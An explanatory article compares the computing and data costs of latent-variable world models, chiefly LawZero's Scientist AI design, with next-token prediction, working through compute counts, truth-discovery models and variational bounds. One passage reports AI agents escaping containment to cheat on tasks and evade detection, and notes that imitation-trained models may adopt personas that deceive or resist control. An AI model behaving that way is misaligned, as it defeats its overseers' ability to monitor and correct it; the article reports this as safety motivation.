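# What latent-variable world models cost in computing and data, compared with next-token prediction

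## The two designs and how their computing cost is counted

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all large ones start out with next-token prediction: a neural network reads existing text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A latent-variable world model instead explains a text through things the text does not show, such as who wrote it, what the writer believed and whether its claims are true. The most developed proposal to build one at scale comes from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025. Its backers hope it will lead to more honest AI. The proposal leaves mostly open how much computing and data the model would need compared with next-token prediction.

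### Predicting a text and explaining it

Next-token prediction splits the probability of a text x into a chain of smaller predictions:

p(x) = p(first token) × p(second token | first) × p(third token | first two) × ...

The vertical bar means "given". Training raises this product or, equivalently, lowers the average negative logarithm of its factors, which researchers call the loss. Nobody has to label the text, because each token serves as the correct answer for the prediction made from the tokens before it. Training also saves computation because the whole text already exists, so the network can make all its predictions for a passage in a single pass.

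A latent-variable model adds a second quantity, z, which stands for an explanation of the text. The probability of the text becomes a sum over all possible explanations:

p(x) = sum over z of p(z) p(x | z)

Here p(z) is the prior, the probability of an explanation before anyone has seen the text, and p(x | z) is the probability of the text if that explanation holds. The part of the model that supplies p(x | z) is the generator. Working backwards from text to explanation gives the posterior:

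p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x)

Consider the sentence "The contractor reports that the bridge is safe." Let z be a yes-or-no variable for whether the bridge is safe, with a prior probability of 0.9 that it is. Suppose the contractor would file this report with probability 0.5 if the bridge is safe and 0.3 if it is not. The probability of the report is then p(x) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48, and the posterior probability that the bridge is safe is 0.45 / 0.48, or about 0.94. If the contractor would file the report with probability 0.5 in both cases, the posterior would equal the prior of 0.9, because the report would carry no information about the bridge. A next-token predictor can learn the 0.48 directly from how often such reports appear. Nothing in its training requires it to split that number into 0.45 for a safe bridge and 0.03 for an unsafe one, which is the split needed to infer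 whether the bridge is safe.

With one variable the sum has two terms. But the sentence also depends on whether the contractor inspected the bridge, whether payment depended on the result, what "safe" meant in the contract, and so on. Thirty yes-or-no variables give about a billion combinations, a hundred give about 10^30, and each combination needs its own run of the generator. If the explanation is free text, the number is far larger: with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible explanations 100 tokens long. The posterior has the same sum in its denominator, so calculating it takes just as much computation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses wet grass as an example. It is easy to say how likely the grass is to be wet if it rained, but saying how likely it is to have rained if the grass is wet requires weighing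 snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other cause that the question does not mention.

One way to approximate the posterior without computing the full sum is to search afresh for good explanations of each text. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, for example, move at random among candidate explanations and spend more time on the probable ones. Bengio and colleagues consider these methods slow and often inaccurate, partly because the search has trouble moving from one cluster of good explanations to another. They prefer amortized inference, which trains a second network, the inference network, to generate explanations of a text in roughly the proportions that the posterior gives them. This training takes a lot of computing but is done only once. Each new text then needs only a quick run of the network, though the results are still approximate.

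### Why anyone would pay for explanations

The main argument for the design is safety. A next-token predictor learns to continue text as its author would have, whoever that was, so the prompt leads it to adopt a persona. Bengio and colleagues point out that some of the people in the training data would deceive others or resist control if they were in the AI's position. Asking such a model for only true statements does not help much, because the training text includes people who promise to tell the truth and then lie or make mistakes.

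*The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of an internet flooded with text saying that the Earth is flat. A plain predictor trained on this text will say so too unless someone corrects it afterwards, and every further copy makes the problem worse. If the training data instead record only that certain people said the Earth is flat, and leave the Earth's shape as a latent variable, more copies improve the model's picture of those people without necessarily changing its estimate of the shape. The extra computing is supposed to let the model distinguish "someone said X" from "X is true".

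It is less clear how much of the safety problem comes from imitation. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Those agents had training beyond text prediction, and changing only the pretraining would not remove whatever the later training contributed. Models trained on next-token prediction also learn something about what is true. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested their model Chinchilla on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Without worked examples in the prompt, it scored 43.6%, against 29.5% for Gopher, a model four times as large trained with the same amount of computing on much less text. They concluded that modelling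 ordinary training text better might be enough to raise scores substantially. But 43.6% is still low, and a right answer does not show that a model internally distinguishes truth from popular opinion.

A second argument concerns data. Bengio and colleagues expect a description of how the world works to be much shorter than a procedure for answering every question about it. For example, the rules of the board game Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large neural network. If the same holds more widely, a modest amount of real data could be enough to learn the world model, which could then produce unlimited synthetic examples for training the inference network. The design would need less real data but more computing. In early 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no attempt to use these inference methods at the scale of the leading AI systems, so it was unknown how much extra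 computing would be needed to save a given amount of data.

LawZero's version of the design is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe in detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. A first stage, contextualization, rewrites raw text so that each record is either a communication act (a named source said something at a certain time) or a factual statement, a form reserved for measurements, program outputs, proofs and hypotheses. The central network, the Predictor, then learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030, for which the Predictor might return 0.05. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that bear on a question, both during training and afterwards, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are.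 Ordinary program code surrounds these components and withholds an answer when the Predictor estimates that the added risk of harm from releasing it is above a set threshold.

No full version exists yet. The 2026 paper states what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and their first use will be as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. Money is less of an obstacle since LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million.

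According to the 2026 paper, a Predictor that came close to its target could, in principle, also do next-token prediction by giving the probability that the text continues in any of the ways that begin with a given token. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would retain the information needed for this with the same architecture, dataset and computing as a standard language model. Taken at face value, their claim implies a cost multiple of about 1, where the cost multiple is the computing the design needs divided by what next-token prediction needs on the same text. They call the claim an engineering requirement and have not tested it. It also seems at odds with the rest of the design, which samples and evaluates explanations during training, work that a plain predictor never does. Checking the claim requires a method for counting the computing each design uses.

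### The counting rule

Researchers measure the computation used in training by counting arithmetic operations. They estimate this number with a rule that *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) set out for the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. Let N be the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Processing a token uses nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so running the network takes about 2N operations per token.

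Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, explain why it costs twice as much as the forward pass. It has to compute two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values that pass between layers, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. That adds 4N, for a total of 6N per token. Training on D tokens thus takes

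C ≈ 6ND

operations. The rule is easy to apply to a latent-variable model. For each part of the design, count how many tokens a network reads or writes, then charge 2N per token if the network only runs and 6N if it also learns.

### The reference run and the reference passage

The reference run for this comparison trains a model with N = 10^10 parameters on D = 2 × 10^11 tokens. By the rule, it takes 6 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 = 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or about 139 days on a machine that sustains 10^15 operations per second.

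The sizes come from experiments on how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger network and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss of their trained models with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the network grows and the third as the amount of text grows. With the product ND held fixed by the budget, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If the two exponents are equal, this reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), so the best number of tokens per parameter is the same at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through this algebra and finds that α ≈ 0.35 and B ≈ 2.85A give the familiar ratio of 20 to 1.

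For a 10-billion-parameter model, the main projection by Hoffmann and colleagues is 205.1 billion tokens and 1.23 × 10^22 operations, almost exactly matching the reference run. Their second method gives 219.5 billion tokens. Their third, which uses the fitted formula with slightly unequal exponents, gives 410.1 billion, so the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable but rough convention.

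By current standards this is a small run. Developers now often train far past 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run for users. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of LLaMA-3 8B, which was trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that took about 60 times the computing of the reference run. The size of the run matters little for a cost multiple, though, because N and D appear in both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancel, provided that the new design's networks grow along with N and its explanations stay the same length relative to the text.

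The reference passage has 500 tokens of text, and the reference run contains 400 million such passages. A latent-variable model adds a 100-token explanation to each passage, in the form of a short list of statements in words. Plain next-token training takes 500 × 6N = 3,000N operations per passage.

| Item | Rule | Operations at N = 10^10 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the network on one token | 2N | 2 × 10^10 |
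| Training on one token | 6N | 6 × 10^10 |
| Running the network on a 100-token explanation | 200N | 2 × 10^12 |
| Plain training on the 500-token passage | 3,000N | 3 × 10^13 |
| Plain training on all 400 million passages | 6ND | 1.2 × 10^22 |

In the bridge example, a generator of N parameters processes 600 tokens to score the passage under one explanation, which takes 1,200N operations. Scoring it under all eight combinations of just three yes-or-no variables takes 9,600N operations, more than three times the total for plain training on the passage. That count doesn't include training any network.

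### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more computation as the text in view gets longer. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, it adds a fraction of about n/(12d) to the computation of a forward pass, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the network's width, the number of values it carries for each token. A 10-billion-parameter model might have 50 layers and a width of 4,096. Attention then adds about 1% for the 600 tokens of the reference passage with its explanation, but at 100,000 tokens it would take twice as much computation as everything else together. So the rule suits short passages with short explanations, but it would badly undercount the computation for a design that processed whole books at once or attached very long explanations.

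The rule is a good approximation within its range. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the training operations in detail for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times 6ND.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that the final step, which turns the network's output into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, takes up a larger share of the computation in small models. Including this step raises the compute count by about 2% for the 10-billion-parameter model with a vocabulary of 50,000, and by about 45% for a network of 12 layers and width 768. For this reason alone, compute ratios measured on small models can change as the models grow.

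A more serious omission for latent-variable models is the difference between reading text and writing it. In plain training the text already exists, so the hardware processes hundreds of tokens in parallel. The inference network has to write an explanation one token at a time, and for each token the chip must fetch all the parameters from memory again. At two bytes per parameter, the reference model takes up 20 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3 terabytes per second needs almost 7 milliseconds to fetch them, while the arithmetic for one token, at 10^15 operations per second, takes 0.02 milliseconds. Writing explanations for several hundred passages at once lets them share each fetch and closes much of the gap, as far as memory allows. Even so, 200N operations spent on writing an explanation will usually take more machine time than 200N spent on reading one. Operation counts therefore tend to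 understate the machine time needed by designs that generate a lot of text during training.

The rule also leaves out the work of obtaining and preparing data. Plain training uses text as it comes, but a model that separates claims from facts needs data on who said what and some statements that someone has checked for truth. Producing these takes both computing and human work, and there is no natural way to convert human work into operations.

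The baseline of 1.2 × 10^22 operations covers only pretraining, the first stage of training for today's leading systems, in which they learn to predict the next token. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that developers add afterward, in which the model produces its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It also leaves out the long chains of reasoning that finished systems often write before they reply. If pretraining took half of the computing a developer used for training, a design that doubled the computing for pretraining would raise the total by only half, assuming the later stages stayed the same. They could not stay the same for Scientist AI, because Bengio and colleagues rule out any training signal that rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers, which excludes much of the reinforcement learning now in use. The Predictor's own training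 objective or the Explainer's reasoning at run time would have to supply whatever skill other systems gain from reinforcement learning.

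## Specifying hidden variables for authors, claims and facts

The first step in building a latent-variable model is to write a generative story, which describes the hidden causes and the order in which they produce the text. The story determines how many unknowns the model has to infer from each passage and how much they depend on one another, so it affects much of the computing and data needed later. To separate what people say from what is true, the story has to start with the state of the world and end with the text.

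### The author-claim-fact model

A simple version has four steps. The world has certain facts f, for example that a bridge is safe. Each author j has beliefs b_j, which depend on the facts but may be wrong, and aims g_j, such as informing the reader or getting paid. When an author writes text number i, these beliefs and aims lead to a claim c_i. The author then puts the claim into words x_i. If a(i) stands for the author of text i and ∏ for a product, the probability of the whole story is

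p(f, b, g, c, x) = p(f) × ∏ over authors j [ p(g_j) p(b_j | f) ] × ∏ over texts i [ p(c_i | b_a(i), g_a(i)) p(x_i | c_i, g_a(i)) ]

Everything except x is hidden, so f, b, g and c together make up the explanation z. The facts affect a text only through what its author believes, so no factor links them directly to the words. A liar and a mistaken author can write the same false sentence, but the liar knows the truth and aims to deceive, while the mistaken author holds a false belief and aims to inform. To tell them apart, the model needs other texts by the same author or other evidence about that person.

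Most working systems merge an author's beliefs and aims into one number, the author's reliability, which is the probability that a claim by this author matches the facts. Suppose source A is right 90% of the time and says X is true, while source B is right 60% of the time and says X is false. Before hearing from either, X is as likely to be true as false. If X is true, the probability of getting these two statements is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If X is false, it is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The even prior cancels, so the probability that X is true is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) = 0.857.

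The calculation gets harder when nobody knows how reliable the sources are. Suppose each source is equally likely to be careful (right 90% of the time) or careless (right 60% of the time). The disagreement over X now leaves its probability at 0.5. Then someone checks an unrelated claim Y and finds that A was right about it and B was wrong. The probability that A is careful rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and the probability that B is careful falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2. This puts A's expected reliability at 0.78 and B's at 0.66, which raises the probability of X to about 0.65. Claims on unrelated subjects become evidence about each other when they share a source, so the model can no longer work out each claim separately.

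Thirty yes-or-no claims and 10 authors of three possible types have 2^30 × 3^10, or about 6.3 × 10^13, joint states. Scoring the reference passage under every state, at 1,200N operations each, would take more than 60,000 times the computation of the whole reference run.

If the underlying facts are unrelated, the claims become independent once the types of all 10 authors are fixed. A problem this small can then be solved by going through the 59,049 combinations of types and handling the 30 claims one at a time for each, which takes about 3.5 million small steps. But with 1,000 authors there are about 10^477 combinations, and real facts are seldom unrelated.

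### What the hardness results imply

A generative story of this kind is a Bayesian network, or belief network. It consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a probability for each variable given its causes. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in arbitrary networks is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the network's size, but some classes of network allow much faster algorithms.

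Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that even approximating the probability, in any sense, is NP-hard with just one observed variable. The chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* adds that this holds for any guaranteed error below 0.5. A program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so no known fast method can guarantee a smaller error than that program on every network.

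These results are about methods that must work on every network, and Dagum and Luby's result covers networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities*, by Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi, reports that Dagum and Luby also showed that efficient approximation is possible when all probabilities are above some fixed positive number. Sources that are right 60% or 90% of the time meet this condition, but links in logic and mathematics do not, because a proved theorem has probability 0 of being false if its axioms hold. A world model for text would contain a great many such links.

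The difficulty also depends on what the model has to produce. Abdelbar and colleagues prove that finding the single most probable explanation stays NP-hard even when the probabilities are bounded, so calculating how likely one statement is can be easier than finding the best complete explanation. Drawing samples can be easier still. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, from the Princeton group LIPS, notes that under reasonable assumptions, a computer can efficiently sample from some distributions whose probabilities it cannot efficiently calculate. Training a network to propose explanations may therefore be feasible, but this result does not show that the posterior for ordinary text is one of the easy cases. The best evidence on typical cases comes from systems that people have built.

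### Systems that infer truth from conflicting sources

Statisticians have fitted models of this kind since the 1970s. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make mistakes in compiling patient records when the true answer is unknown. The data included 315 ratings of 45 patients by five anaesthetists, one of whom rated every patient three times. The EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", starts with a guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

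Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, applied the idea to websites that disagree about who wrote a book or directed a film. Their latent truth model gives each source one rate for how often it lists a true fact and another for how often it leaves out a false one. Separate rates are useful because some sources are incomplete but seldom wrong. For example, a bookseller that names only the first author of each book gives little evidence against the second author. The model first draws both rates for every source, then whether each fact is true, and finally whether each source lists it.

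Zhao and colleagues inferred which facts were true using Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. The program first labels every fact true or false at random. It then redraws each label in turn, according to how reliable the fact's sources appear given all the other labels. Each pass takes time proportional to the number of claims. The book data had 48,153 claims from 879 sellers about 2,420 possible book-author pairs. Trying every combination of labels for those pairs would have meant checking about 10^728 cases.

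On 100 hand-checked books, the latent truth model labelled 99.5% of the book-author pairs correctly, against 88.0% for majority voting. On film data with 108,873 claims from 12 sources, the figures were 89.2% and 82.1%. Voting did about as well as the model on books when it accepted any author that roughly a fifth of the sellers listed, but finding the right threshold takes labelled data, which the model does not need.

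The model needs some prior assumptions, such as Zhao and colleagues' assumption that sources seldom list false facts. Without it, the model could swap true and false throughout and still fit the data well. In tests on artificial data, accuracy stayed near 100% until source quality dropped below about 0.6, and it fell to roughly chance when sources left out only 30% of false facts.

A hundred passes of inference over the film data took 5.3 seconds on a 2012 workstation, or about half a microsecond per claim per pass. That suggests roughly 10^5 operations per claim for all hundred passes, about a hundred million times fewer than the large generator uses to score one passage under one explanation. So when the claims are already in a table, working out which sources to trust takes very little computing. Almost all of the computing in a text-based model goes into reading and writing language with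 a large network.

The largest test, by Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (*Knowledge-Based Trust*, 2015), used 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from over 2 billion web pages. Each fact was a triple such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). They found that the programs made far more errors than the pages did, so their model has two layers of hidden variables, one for the true value and one for what each page actually stated. A page with accuracy A states the true value with probability A and each of n possible false values with probability (1 − A)/n.

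In their worked example, four pages state that Obama is American, two state that he is Kenyan and two don't give his nationality. Five extraction programs of varying reliability return each country 12 times, so counting extractions gives a tie. The extra layer lets the model infer what each page states by comparing the programs with one another. If pages are right 60% of the time and there are ten possible false answers, each page multiplies the odds of its answer by 15 relative to an answer that no page gives. The model then assigns a probability of 0.995 to the USA and 0.004 to Kenya.

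On the real data, the second layer reduced the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.131 to 0.105. Starting from source accuracies estimated with Freebase, a database of known facts, reduced it further to 0.054. The known facts therefore helped more than the second layer did, though this comparison probably overstates their benefit because Freebase also supplied many of the labels used for scoring. The system had enough correctly extracted facts to rate about 119 million pages. Dong and colleagues checked 100 websites with scores above 0.9 by hand and judged 85 of them trustworthy.

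The high rate of extraction errors is a concern for Scientist AI because the design treats each contextualized record as an observed truth. If a program wrongly records that an article's author claimed X, the data will contain a false observation. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and propose checks to find them.

### Sources that copy each other

All of these calculations multiply probabilities as though the sources wrote independently. Suppose three more pages copy the Kenyan claim from a page that already makes it. Kenya then has five pages against four, and a model that treats them as independent raises the probability of Kenya from 0.004 to about 0.94. It also lowers its estimate of how reliable the accurate pages are, which makes the mistake harder to undo. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues describe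 a real case, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs that spread from one outlet to others.

However, a few shared mistakes are much stronger evidence of copying than many shared true answers. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, observed that independent sources often agree on the truth but seldom on the same mistake. Suppose two sources are each wrong 20% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2² / 10 = 0.004. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, that probability is about 0.16, or 40 times as high, while the probability that they share the true answer rises only from 0.64 to 0.77.

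Finding the copiers and finding the wrong answers each depend on the other, so Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava alternate between the two. In their small example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. Majority voting gets three of the five employers wrong, but accounting for both copying and each source's accuracy gets all five right. The method compares sources in pairs, though, and 119 million pages make about 7 × 10^15 pairs. In 2015 the Google team still considered copy detection across billions of web sources an open problem.

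This weakens one of the arguments for the design. LawZero assumes, in its example of an internet flooded with flat-Earth text, that further copies need not change the model's estimate of the Earth's shape. But in the author-claim-fact formula above, each additional author who makes the claim changes that estimate, unless the model already gives that author's claims no weight. The model needs more hidden variables to get the intended behavior, including who copied whom and common influences such as a press release or a shared ideology. These variables link authors and remove many of the shortcuts that made the small examples easy.

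### What free text adds

The systems described so far worked with tables. Someone had already decided which questions to include and what counted as an answer, and the programs only had to determine which answers were true. The Google extraction programs used a fixed list of relations and extracted only one triple from each of more than a billion pages. Most of the content of those pages did not fit the table.

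In free text, the model has to identify a claim before it can estimate whether the claim is true. "The bridge is safe", "the bridge passed inspection" and "there is no cause for alarm" are related but different claims, and an author may hedge, joke or quote someone else. The factor p(x | c), which the table-based systems could replace with a few error rates, therefore requires a full language model. The number n of possible false answers is also undefined. Omissions matter too, because when Zhao and colleagues ignored them, their model labelled every fact true. But they are harder to interpret in free text, since a newspaper article leaves out nearly everything and there is no list of what it might have mentioned.

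### Hidden vectors and hidden sentences

A designer also has to choose whether the hidden variables are vectors or sentences. A vector is a list of numbers whose meaning the network learns during training. The table compares a vector as wide as the example network with the 100-token explanation of the reference passage.

| | Hidden vector | Hidden sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4,096 numbers | 100 tokens |
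| Operations for the generator to read it | 2N | 200N |
| Operations to score the 500-token passage with it | about 1,000N | 1,200N |
| Number of possible values | about 10^19,700 at 16 bits per number | about 10^470 |
| How training can improve it | Small changes to the numbers | Trying different words |
| Whether people can read it | Not directly | Yes |

A vector has far more possible values than a sentence, but searching among them is easier. A small change to a vector usually has a small effect on the probability of the text, so the training procedure can calculate which way to move. Changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning, and there are no gradual steps between "safe" and "unsafe". Reading a 100-token explanation adds only about 20% to the compute needed for scoring. Writing explanations and searching for good ones add more compute than reading them.

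Designers might accept those computing and data requirements because variables written as sentences let people ask the model questions. No part of a hidden vector is labeled as the answer to "Is the bridge safe?" Researchers can train a second program to read such answers from the vector, but the training requires examples with known answers, and a variable is hidden because those examples are missing. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on Scientist AI, Bengio (2025) says that variables in a classical model get their meaning from examples of their values, while each variable in his design is a statement in ordinary language and gets its meaning from the text. He expects a network that has learned language to generalize to statements it has never seen, much as current language models do. Whether "true" keeps its ordinary meaning in such a network is a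 separate problem, which depends on the supply of verified facts.

### LawZero's statements, Explainer and Predictor

Bengio and colleagues treat sentences as yes-or-no variables. Each sentence must be either true or false, so "Yoshua uttered Hello!" qualifies but "Hello!" does not. The number of such statements is unlimited, and the theory does not fix how they depend on each other. It allows any causal structure that a computer program can express and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. The author-claim-fact model and its versions with copying are among these structures. The system would have to learn from the data which structure fits, which is a far larger problem than estimating error rates within a known structure.

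To make this manageable, the design considers only the few statements that the Explainer proposes for each record. The Explainer can also propose an order in which the statements depend on each other, and the system samples their truth values from the Predictor's probabilities. The Explainer and the Predictor therefore share the role of an inference network, and the Predictor also acts as the generator. In their 2025 outline, Bengio and colleagues described a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions.

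Given the record "The contractor reported that the bridge is safe", the Explainer might propose the statements "The bridge is safe", "The contractor inspected the bridge" and "The contractor's fee depended on a favorable report". The Predictor estimates the probability that the first statement is true, then the second given the first, and so on, and finally the probability of the record given the truth values drawn. Training adjusts the Predictor so that its probabilities account for the records and agree with each other. In the earlier bridge example, if the Predictor returns 0.9 for a safe bridge, 0.5 for the report given a safe bridge and 0.48 for the report overall, it must return about 0.94 for a safe bridge given the report. If it returns 0.99, the training objective should penalize the contradiction. This gives the Predictor a training signal about statements that nobody has labelled.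 At run time, the system can average over several sets of proposed statements to improve an answer.

The computing needed for these estimates depends on the implementation. Suppose the reference explanation has five statements of 20 tokens each. They have 32 combinations of truth values, but drawing one combination at a time avoids scoring them all. If the Predictor processes the passage and the full list again for each statement, the five estimates take 5 × 1,200N = 6,000N operations, twice the 3,000N of plain training on the passage. This excludes the operations for training the network on the estimates. If the Predictor keeps its intermediate results from one statement to the next, the total is closer to 1,200N.

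Under Requirement 4.6 of the 2026 paper, when a record reports that someone claimed X, the Explainer's proposed statements must include X itself as a fact about the world. Without this rule, the Predictor would get little practice in judging factual statements outside science and mathematics, because most text consists of claims that nobody has verified. The Explainer might also explain every claim by its social setting, such as the author's colleagues saying the same thing, and never address whether it is true. Bengio said in his talk that including "X is true" forces the model to commit itself at every step.

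The rule guarantees that the statement appears among the explanations, but the statement may not explain anything. A contractor might, for instance, file the same report about any bridge, whatever its condition. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually be useful, because one fact can explain what many people say in different places and languages. If a compound has a certain property, for example, that can explain what laboratory reports, textbooks and patents say about it. They say experiments need to test this assumption, and suggest inspecting the Explainer's proposals and checking whether the Predictor's answers about facts are consistent with its answers about what people claim.

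The assumption seems reasonable for engineering and chemistry, where people tend to discover their mistakes. It is weaker where most authors repeat each other, since a shared tradition may explain their texts as compactly as the truth would. Tests by Zhao and colleagues show a related limit, as their model did little better than chance once the sources were poor enough.

Requirement 4.6 also makes explanations longer. The statement "X is true" has to contain X, so a 500-token passage of 20 claims, each 25 tokens long, needs about 500 tokens of factual statements before the Explainer adds anything about the author's knowledge or aims. Scoring the passage then takes 2,000N operations per explanation instead of 1,200N. Bengio and colleagues rely on the same words naming both a fact and the content of claims about it, so that evidence from different authors bears on a single variable. A short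 label such as "claim 7 is true" would avoid the repetition but lose this connection. The 100-token explanation of the reference passage therefore has room for about four claims of this length.

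## Training the inference network with a variational bound

A latent-variable model needs an inference network that takes a text and generates likely explanations of it, but no dataset pairs texts with their correct explanations. The usual solution is to maximize a variational bound, which is never higher than the log-probability of the text and can be estimated from a few sampled explanations. Maximizing the bound also trains the generator, so both networks can learn together from raw text.

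### The bound

Let q(z | x) be the probability that the inference network writes explanation z after reading text x. Multiplying and dividing every term of the sum over explanations by q leaves the sum unchanged:

log p(x) = log of the sum over z of q(z | x) × [ p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x) ]

The right-hand side is now the logarithm of an average over explanations that the network writes. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

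log p(x) ≥ average over q(z | x) of [ log p(x | z) + log p(z) − log q(z | x) ]

The quantity in brackets is the score of one explanation. The generator computes the first two terms by processing the explanation and then the passage, and the inference network computes the third. We can therefore estimate the bound from a few samples, without summing over 10^470 possible explanations.

The gap between log p(x) and the bound is the average over q of log q(z | x) − log p(z | x), which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the true posterior. It is zero only when q equals the posterior. Since log p(x) does not depend on the inference network, any change to the network that raises the bound brings q closer to the posterior.

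In the bridge example, the report has probability 0.48, and log 0.48 is −0.734 nats (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms). An inference network that assigns equal probability to "safe" and "unsafe" gives a bound of −1.459, which is 0.725 too low. Using the prior of 0.9 gives a bound only 0.010 too low, and using the true posterior of about 0.94 makes the bound equal to log 0.48.

Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, derived a tighter version from K explanations. Each has a weight w = p(z) p(x | z) / q(z | x), whose logarithm is the score, and the new bound averages the weights before taking the logarithm:

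log p(x) ≥ average of log [ (w₁ + w₂ + ... + w_K) / K ]

"Importance Weighted Autoencoders" proves that this bound never gets looser as the number of samples, K, grows, and that it approaches log p(x) if the importance weights have an upper limit. For the network that gives the two states of the bridge equal probability, using two samples instead of one reduces the gap between the bound and log p(x) from 0.725 to 0.363.

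### One training step and its cost

Suppose both networks have N parameters. Training on the reference passage then takes four steps:

1. The inference network reads the 500 tokens of text and writes K explanations of 100 tokens each.
2. The generator reads each explanation followed by the passage, which gives the explanation's weight.
3. Training adjusts the generator to make the explanations and the passage more probable, counting each explanation in proportion to its weight.
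4. Training adjusts the inference network to make high-scoring explanations more probable.

With K = 1, the inference network processes 600 tokens in step 1, which takes 1,200N operations. Steps 2 and 3 are the forward and backward passes of ordinary training on 600 tokens, so they take 3,600N. Training the inference network on the same 600 tokens takes another 3,600N. The total is 8,400N, which is 2.8 times the 3,000N needed for plain next-token training.

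With four explanations per passage (K = 4), the inference network reads the passage once and writes 400 tokens, for 1,800N. The generator trains on four sequences of 600 tokens, for 14,400N, and the inference network trains on 900 tokens, for 5,400N. The total is 21,600N, or 7.2 times the computation of the reference run. For any K, the total is 4,000N + 4,400N × K. On the machine that would finish the reference run in 139 days, the design would need about 390 days with one explanation per passage and 1,000 days with four. Operation counts understate the machine time, because the inference network would write 160 billion tokens at K = 4, almost as many as the training text contains, and writing is slower than reading.

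The generator accounts for most of the total at K = 4 because it must process the 500-token passage again for each explanation. The explanation comes before the passage, so all the generator's intermediate results for the passage depend on it. The inference network processes the passage first and can reuse that work for all its explanations. The table shows how the compute multiple changes with the design.

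| Change to the basic design | K = 1 | K = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Inference network with a tenth of the parameters | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Explanations of 50 tokens | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| Explanations of 500 tokens | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Inference network rereads the passage for each explanation | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Generator learns from only one of the K explanations | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Small inference network, and generator learns from one explanation | 1.4 | 2.6 |

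Shorter explanations save little computation, since most of it goes into processing the passage. Longer ones add a lot, which matters for LawZero's design because its rule on factual statements can make an explanation as long as the passage.

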